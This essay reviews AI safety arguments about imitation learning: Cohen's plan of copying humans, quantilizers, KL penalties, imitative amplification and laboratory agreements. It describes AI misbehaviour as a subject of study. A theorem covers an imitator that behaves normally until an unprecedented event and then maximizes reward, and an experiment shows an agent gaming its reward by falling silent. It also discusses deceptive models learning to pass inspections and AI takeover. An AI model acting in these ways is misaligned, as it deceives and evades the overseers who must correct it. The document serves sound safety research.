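Dai asked what would stop seven billion copies with slightly inhuman values from taking over. Cohen replied that the operators could control them as governments control people, only more easily, and called the arrangement "a dictator's dream". The operators choose everything the copies see. In the household, certain messages came before real rewards or punishments, so a copy will respond to those messages as the household did. The operators can also make a copy happy with only a little computation, without the money it usually takes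 to make a person happy, and they have total surveillance.

That effectively addresses the fear of a rebellion, provided the copies keep responding to rewards as people do. It does not answer shminux's objection, because the operators are people too, and they would have more power than anyone in history. Dai made this objection, saying that running such a system could corrupt the values of the real humans in charge. Dai also doubted that anyone had found a very robust way to keep control over so many people, and worried that building the system could set off a war. Cohen granted that the arrangement was already "teetering at the edge of existential catastrophe", since the copies might experience being prisoners, though careful design of the training data might avoid this.

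The number of copies also changes which risks matter. Suppose a copy has one chance in a million of doing something terrible on any given day. We would trust a person with that record, but seven billion such copies would do about 7,000 terrible things a day. Humanity survives its crime rate partly because criminals are different people with different plans, whereas copies of one household share the same weaknesses, so an argument that corrupts one may corrupt them all. Operators could reduce this danger by copying many households. Cohen described a method that labels each household's data so that operators can choose whom the system imitates.

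All of this assumes that the copies are accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticizing a related proposal of Christiano's, doubted that imperfect imitations would keep the goodness of the people they imitate, particularly when developers build new imitations out of old ones. A thought experiment from the same debate gives some reason for optimism. If humans tried their hardest to help a group of aliens without causing a catastrophe, they would get many details of alien life wrong. But there aren't many ways to wipe out a civilization, and most are easy to recognize in advance, so the humans could misunderstand a great deal and still avoid them. This argument seems right for extinction, but it is much less reassuring about gradual harms such as manipulation, which a helper might commit without noticing.

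### Learning over months

People in a new position also learn. Someone who takes over a dangerous factory judges its risks poorly in the first week and much better after a year. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a frozen imitator can't reproduce this process. It can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not how that person changes during the month, at least not well enough to extend to years of work in a field that the training data don't cover.

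Byrnes compares this with training a network to imitate another program that is learning to play a video game. Over millions of steps, the program improves by changing its own weights. The imitator has to reproduce the effects of all those changes while its own weights stay frozen. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could do this, because one of those programs would be the game-player's learning algorithm. Real neural networks consider a much narrower range. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Cohen's idealized imitator, but it may apply to anything developers could build today.

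Some readers thought Byrnes was too confident, because a language model can write notes to itself and read them later, and a model with good notes might not need new weights. Byrnes replied that notes are only as useful as the reader's understanding allows. For a model with no knowledge of matrices, each sentence in a linear algebra textbook would explain one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. The readers answered that a capable model could write explanations suited to how it reads and build on them one at a time, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

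Developers could instead let the imitator keep changing its weights after deployment, but its safety then depends on the objective of those changes. If an imitator learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and developers then train it further to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. Cole Wyeth hopes to avoid this with better algorithms that have imitation as their only objective and copy how people learn along with everything else. The learner that asks when unsure already keeps to that objective, since it updates only on what the human does. Its judgment in a new job can therefore improve only as fast as that of the people it asks, who learn at human speed.

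## Whether imitation can do enough

An imitator that is as safe as its demonstrator may also be no more capable. One critic of Cohen and Hutter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but attributed this only to their lack of godlike powers, and added that there are countless ways to make AI safe by making it weak. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly argued that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that imitators that beat people typically do so by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. The paper judged imitation unlikely to stay competitive in the long run, though imitators might be useful as research assistants in the meantime.

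In Cohen's plan, the copies would do jobs that people can already do, so they would need little advantage over people beyond speed and numbers. But the plan works only if the copies are about as good as people at those jobs and arrive before anyone builds something dangerous, and critics doubt that either condition will be met.

### The robot that learns to fail

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

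By many natural measures, this robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. If the robot's distribution comes first in the KL formula, a robot that always fails is about 4.3 bits from the person, while one that ever stacks the blocks slowly is infinitely far away, because the person never does that. Yet everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly rather than fail. Christiano concludes that developers can't have a guarantee that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do, and that they shouldn't want one.

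Cohen replied under *Just Imitate Humans?* that a poor learner could fail like this, but a good one will pick up every human ability it can learn. Cohen thinks that complaining that the imitator should just solve the task amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. Cohen would also prefer a more capable method if someone showed that it was safe.

The reply works better for keystrokes than for blocks, because a computer can type anything a person can. But to type the solution to a puzzle, a model also has to work it out, and if it can't think the puzzle through as a person does, it has the same problem as the robot.

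### Which system comes first

In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that dangerous goal-pursuing systems may arrive before safe imitators. A safe imitator has to model people in great detail, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can safely get wrong. A system that pursues a goal needs to model people only as well as the goal requires, and it could probably kill everyone without a very detailed model. Dai noted that reinforcement learners tend to reach human level in multiplayer video games before imitators do.

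Cohen granted that reinforcement learning needs far less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But Cohen argued that taking over the world is different, because the system has to predict how people would reason about its moves and how it could fool them. It also has to predict what people would do under many plans it never carries out, whereas an imitator only has to model one household in the situations that actually arise.

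Cohen's rough estimate was that if it takes h steps of training to predict people well, an imitator could write phishing messages at a human level after about h steps, and an ideal reinforcement learner could take over the world after h + d steps. Cohen thought d was much smaller than h.

Even on this estimate, imitators arrive only shortly before the more dangerous systems, so a careful laboratory would need to be in the lead already and use its imitators quickly. Language models have since confirmed Cohen's claim about the order, because developers first trained them to predict human text and only then trained them with reinforcement learning. They also show how short the gap can be, since developers can build the more dangerous system from a good imitator.

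### Quantilized imitation

Developers could get better results from an imitator by drawing many suggestions from it and using one of the best. Jessica Taylor made this idea precise in 2016 with the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that we trust, such as a learned model of what a person would do, and a score for how useful each action looks. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution. At q = 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer gets closer to always taking the best-scoring action that the person might conceivably take.

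If B(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability P(a) satisfies

P(a) ≤ B(a) / q,

because the quantilizer discards everything except a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up the rest to fill the gap. Suppose a person in some job would cause a disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most one time in 10,000, even if every disaster had an excellent score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by giving people some other fatal disease. Hardly any person would try this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to. Taylor also proved that, among strategies that limit the expected harm in this way, none achieves a better score.

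The protection weakens quickly if the system quantilizes at every step. With q = 0.5, a single choice becomes at most twice as likely, but a plan that takes twenty particular choices in a row can become 2^20 (about a million) times as likely, so the bound no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the hidden costs of different steps are independent. A catastrophe that results from twenty steps that each look harmless violates that assumption. Developers could instead have the system quantilize over whole plans, so that the factor 1/q applies only once, but the system would then have to draw and score a great many plans.

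Another difficulty is that a very accurate model of a person may predict one action with near-certainty, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from. Developers could vary the person's imagined circumstances, for example by reordering a list of options, though some variations would just make the decisions worse.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the method on three games with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, though the aim was to keep moving without falling. In Video Pinball, a player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. People had recorded 901, 3,835 and 380 games respectively. The plain imitator learned from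 all the recordings, while each quantilizer learned only from the best-scoring fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01.

In all three games, the reinforcement learners gamed the score and did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01, which in effect meant copying the best 38 or so recordings. Larger values of q brought little improvement there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract overstates these results by reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

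The theory favors quantilizers only under some conditions. An action's hidden value is whatever matters about it that the score leaves out. If hidden value can be very bad but never very good, as in Video Pinball, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If it can be unboundedly good as well as bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee, since the demonstrator's average may depend on rare, very good actions that a quantilizer would discard because their scores are mediocre. Long-term decisions in the real world look more like the second case.

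Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing a language model adds little safety. A single sample from a model prompted to write as a good person is about as safe and capable as a good person. Taking the best of many samples makes the answer more powerful by making it less typical. The model might then be writing as a better biologist than any now alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Choosing the best of a hundred answers also takes a hundred times the computation and provides only about 6.6 bits of selection, so a bigger model may be a better use of that computation.

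One reader replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and that developers could avoid much of the computation by training a second model on the selected answers. The same reader was more worried that the base distribution itself might be unsafe. Jermyn's objection still limits what the method can do for Cohen's plan. A quantilizer can match an imitator's best work at a known increase in risk, but anything far beyond human ability is so rare in the base distribution that selecting for it leaves the guarantee too weak to mean much.

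### Penalties for leaving an imitator

Developers of current language models use a softer restraint, the KL penalty, which belongs to the same mathematical family. Let s(x) be the score of action x, and let the agent choose the distribution P that maximizes

(average score under P) − γ · D_r(P ‖ B).

The number γ sets how much the agent loses by departing from the base distribution B. D_r is the Rényi divergence of order r,

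D_r(P ‖ B) = 1/(r − 1) · log Σ P(x) · [P(x)/B(x)]^(r−1).

A very large γ gives plain imitation whatever the order. As r approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence, and the best policy is

P(x) ∝ B(x) · e^(s(x)/γ),

which is the base distribution with high-scoring actions made exponentially more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same formula for language models. As r goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/B(x). The best policy is then to raise the top-scoring actions as far as a common cap allows and drop the rest, which is quantilizing.

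The two agents can differ greatly in how often they choose a disaster. Suppose the one-in-a-million disaster scores 20γ higher than every other action. The KL-penalized agent multiplies its relative weight by e^20, or about 485 million, so it chooses the disaster 99.8% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 still chooses it at most one time in 10,000.

The stricter cap can keep an AI from solving problems it is able to solve, as a Sudoku example shows. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku, but the AI can't do it the way the person does. Its model of the person then rarely produces a correct grid. A quantilizer built on that model will also rarely solve the puzzle, unless q is tiny. An agent with a finite r can solve it, but may do so by making some grids vastly more likely than the model did, so nothing guarantees that it works in a humanlike way. The same problem arises in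 Christiano's example of the robot and its blocks.

These calculations assume the base distribution is trustworthy. In their work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues show that when it is only a learned model of a trustworthy person, an agent can be close to the model without being close to the person. If the model predicts that the person commits some act 1% of the time, an agent that does so incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from a person who never commits the act is infinite.

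The main theorem is about new situations. For every hypothesis about the person, a Bayesian imitator also gives weight to a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. Past data can't lower the variant's weight relative to the original, because both made the same predictions. The variant starts with less weight only because it needs extra instructions to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans, along with one number that depends on the history. If these take Δ bits, the variant has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and the agent can switch to maximizing reward while adding about Δ bits of KL divergence.

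This qualifies Cohen's 2019 argument that the records quickly eliminate a powerful planner. They eliminate a planner that would already have acted, but one that waits for a new event keeps a small share of the probability. That is tolerable in a plain imitator. If Δ were 20, the imitator would follow the waiting planner about one time in a million when the event came. But a reward-seeking agent with a KL budget of 20 bits could follow it every time.

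More data hardly helps, because the only part of the bound that grows is the length of the event's description, which increases as the simplest events happen one by one. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare the situation to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

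They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early on to switch to silence. The student then said nothing either, so the agent kept earning half the maximum reward while using almost no more of its budget. The 10-nat agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

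A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, while silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

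To fix this, Cohen and colleagues would use the learner that asks when unsure as the base. As long as the truth is among that learner's surviving hypotheses, a KL limit measured from the learner is at least as strict as one measured from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models, and Cohen and colleagues expect at best "decently-superhuman performance" from the combination. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies another restraint, in which the agent treats a very large loss as possible even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes less likely to try novel schemes.

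### Imitative amplification

Christiano suggested in *Against mimicry* that a machine could imitate a person who has AI help. Imitative amplification repeats this step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which a human answers questions while consulting a model, and developers train the model to imitate the answers they produce together. The human then consults the improved model and gives better answers, which the model learns to imitate.

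The gains could be large. Suppose the human spends an hour on each question and can ask the model ten smaller questions. If the model starts as a faithful copy of the unaided human, the first assisted answer contains 11 hours of thought, and an answer in the next round contains 111. After six rounds, an answer contains over a million hours, or about 127 years. This assumes that every copy is faithful and that the work divides neatly. With unlimited training, the process approaches an endless tree of humans consulting humans, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

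Hubinger assesses two versions. In the first, the human and model together inspect the new model for deception or anything else catastrophic whenever the training target changes. The second adds what Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, which makes the inspection part of the training, so the model learns both to imitate and to lower the inspectors' estimate of the risk.

Both versions are outer aligned if the tree of humans is, and Hubinger is hopeful that it is, since developers choose the people and can instruct them. But a tree of people may behave differently from any person in it, just as societies do things that no member would decide to do. A corrupting argument that persuades one person in the tree could also spread to the others. Strict instructions would reduce the danger but make the tree less useful. In the extreme case, people allowed to answer only arithmetic questions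 would be very safe but couldn't help with anything else.

For inner alignment, periodic inspection may come too late, after a model has become deceptive and begun to hide it. Building inspection into training could steer the model away from deception from the start, but could also teach it to pass inspections without being safe. Hubinger suggests that inspectors check for something easier to verify, such as whether the model chooses its answers by how close they are to the tree's answers, regardless of their consequences.

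A method is training-competitive if a leading team could use it without losing its lead. Hubinger thinks imitating human language can compete for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Either version could fail if no model ever passes inspection. Inspecting during training takes more of the overseers' effort, but makes a model more likely to pass. A method is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want from it, which depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. Some problems may need an insight that no tree of people working on smaller parts could reproduce, and amplification won't solve those.

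Cohen had a more practical worry in 2019. If the real human always acts as the manager, the model stops getting human examples of the smaller jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. Cohen preferred the design that calls in a person for whichever job the system is unsure about.

None of Hubinger's eleven proposals is plain imitation, though Hubinger mentions in passing that a model might acquire agency by imitating a human instead of through reinforcement learning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) assesses plain imitation and finds many of the same safety benefits as in its own proposal, but no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the people it copies. It instead proposes having a model predict people it has never seen, such as the researchers who might exist under some imagined condition. The resulting work could be better than any known person's, but would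 still be limited to what a conceivable person could produce.

### Agreement among laboratories

Cohen's 2019 plan required all serious laboratories to stick to imitating humans, but they have trained every leading language model with reinforcement learning as well. They would also give up more by agreeing to the plan now than in 2019, because AI models now prove theorems that no human had proved, an ability that existed only in theory then.

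Laboratories might more easily reach a weaker agreement, such as one that limits how far AI may exceed human ability. That wouldn't meet Cohen's condition, because it would allow superhuman AI and let laboratories train it by reinforcement learning.

How laboratories measure ability could also cause trouble for supporters of imitation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is another form of an imitator's log-probability score. If laboratories limited ability as measured by perplexity, one that had reached the limit could still make its model more capable with reinforcement learning, but it couldn't make the model better at predicting what people write.
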